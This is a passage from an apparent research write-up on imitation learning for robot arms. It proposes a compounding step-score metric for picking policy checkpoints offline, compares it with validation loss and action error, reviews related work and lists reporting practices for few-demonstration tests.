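$$p_t=\exp\big(-\max(\delta_t/\eta_t-1,\,0)\big),$$

and the score of a recording with $T$ steps is the average of the running products:

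$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_1p_2\cdots p_t.$$

The full method combines separate scores for different kinds of movement, such as translation and rotation. A deviation within the tolerance does not lower the score, while one of 2.6 times the tolerance gives a step score of about 0.2. If that is the only large error in 100 steps, the recording's score is 0.35 when the error comes at step 20 and 0.83 when it comes at step 80. An ordinary average would give both recordings the same score. Multiplying the step scores reflects how errors compound, since an early mistake makes the rest of the recording a poor guide to what the policy will encounter.

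The next table shows results for eight simulated tasks, with 10 training seeds per task and 12 checkpoints per seed. The off-manifold norm measures how far an action lies outside the range of the expert's actions in nearby states.

| Measure on ten held-out demonstrations | Rank correlation with success | How often it picks the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 25% |
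| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | 0% |

The interval for validation loss runs from 0.01 to 0.93, so RACE's lead over it on demonstrations is uncertain. The lead is much clearer when successful policy runs replace the demonstrations, with a correlation of 0.79 for RACE and −0.10 for validation loss. The poor result for action error seems to conflict with Cowling's advice to use it to decide when to stop training. But Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so didn't test whether success rises as action error falls during training.

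RACE probably also fails to detect arms that never start, because it too scores a policy only on recorded successes. It also requires holding out some demonstrations, which leaves less training data when there are only ten recordings and is impossible when there is only one.

Researchers have looked for other substitutes since at least 2021, when Hussenot and colleagues studied model selection without rewards. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) selected policies by criteria such as an estimated reward, and found that adversarial methods then gave widely varying results. For a single demonstration, *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) divides the discriminator's reward for the policy by its reward for the expert, in the hope that the discriminator's errors cancel out. Computing this ratio requires data from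 the policy's own runs, so it doesn't solve the offline problem.

### What a fair test should report

A test with few demonstrations should report:

- the number of recordings and steps per task, who made the recordings, and any further data used for pretraining, validation or tuning;
- results for several random selections of the demonstrations, as well as several training seeds;
- the number of passes through the data at each dataset size;
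- the rule for choosing settings and checkpoints, the number of test runs it used, and the score of the chosen policy in fresh runs;
- how far the test's starting states are from the recorded ones, and how well a blind replay and a nearest-neighbour lookup do from the same states;
- the score of plain BC with the same network and the same effort spent on tuning its regularisation.
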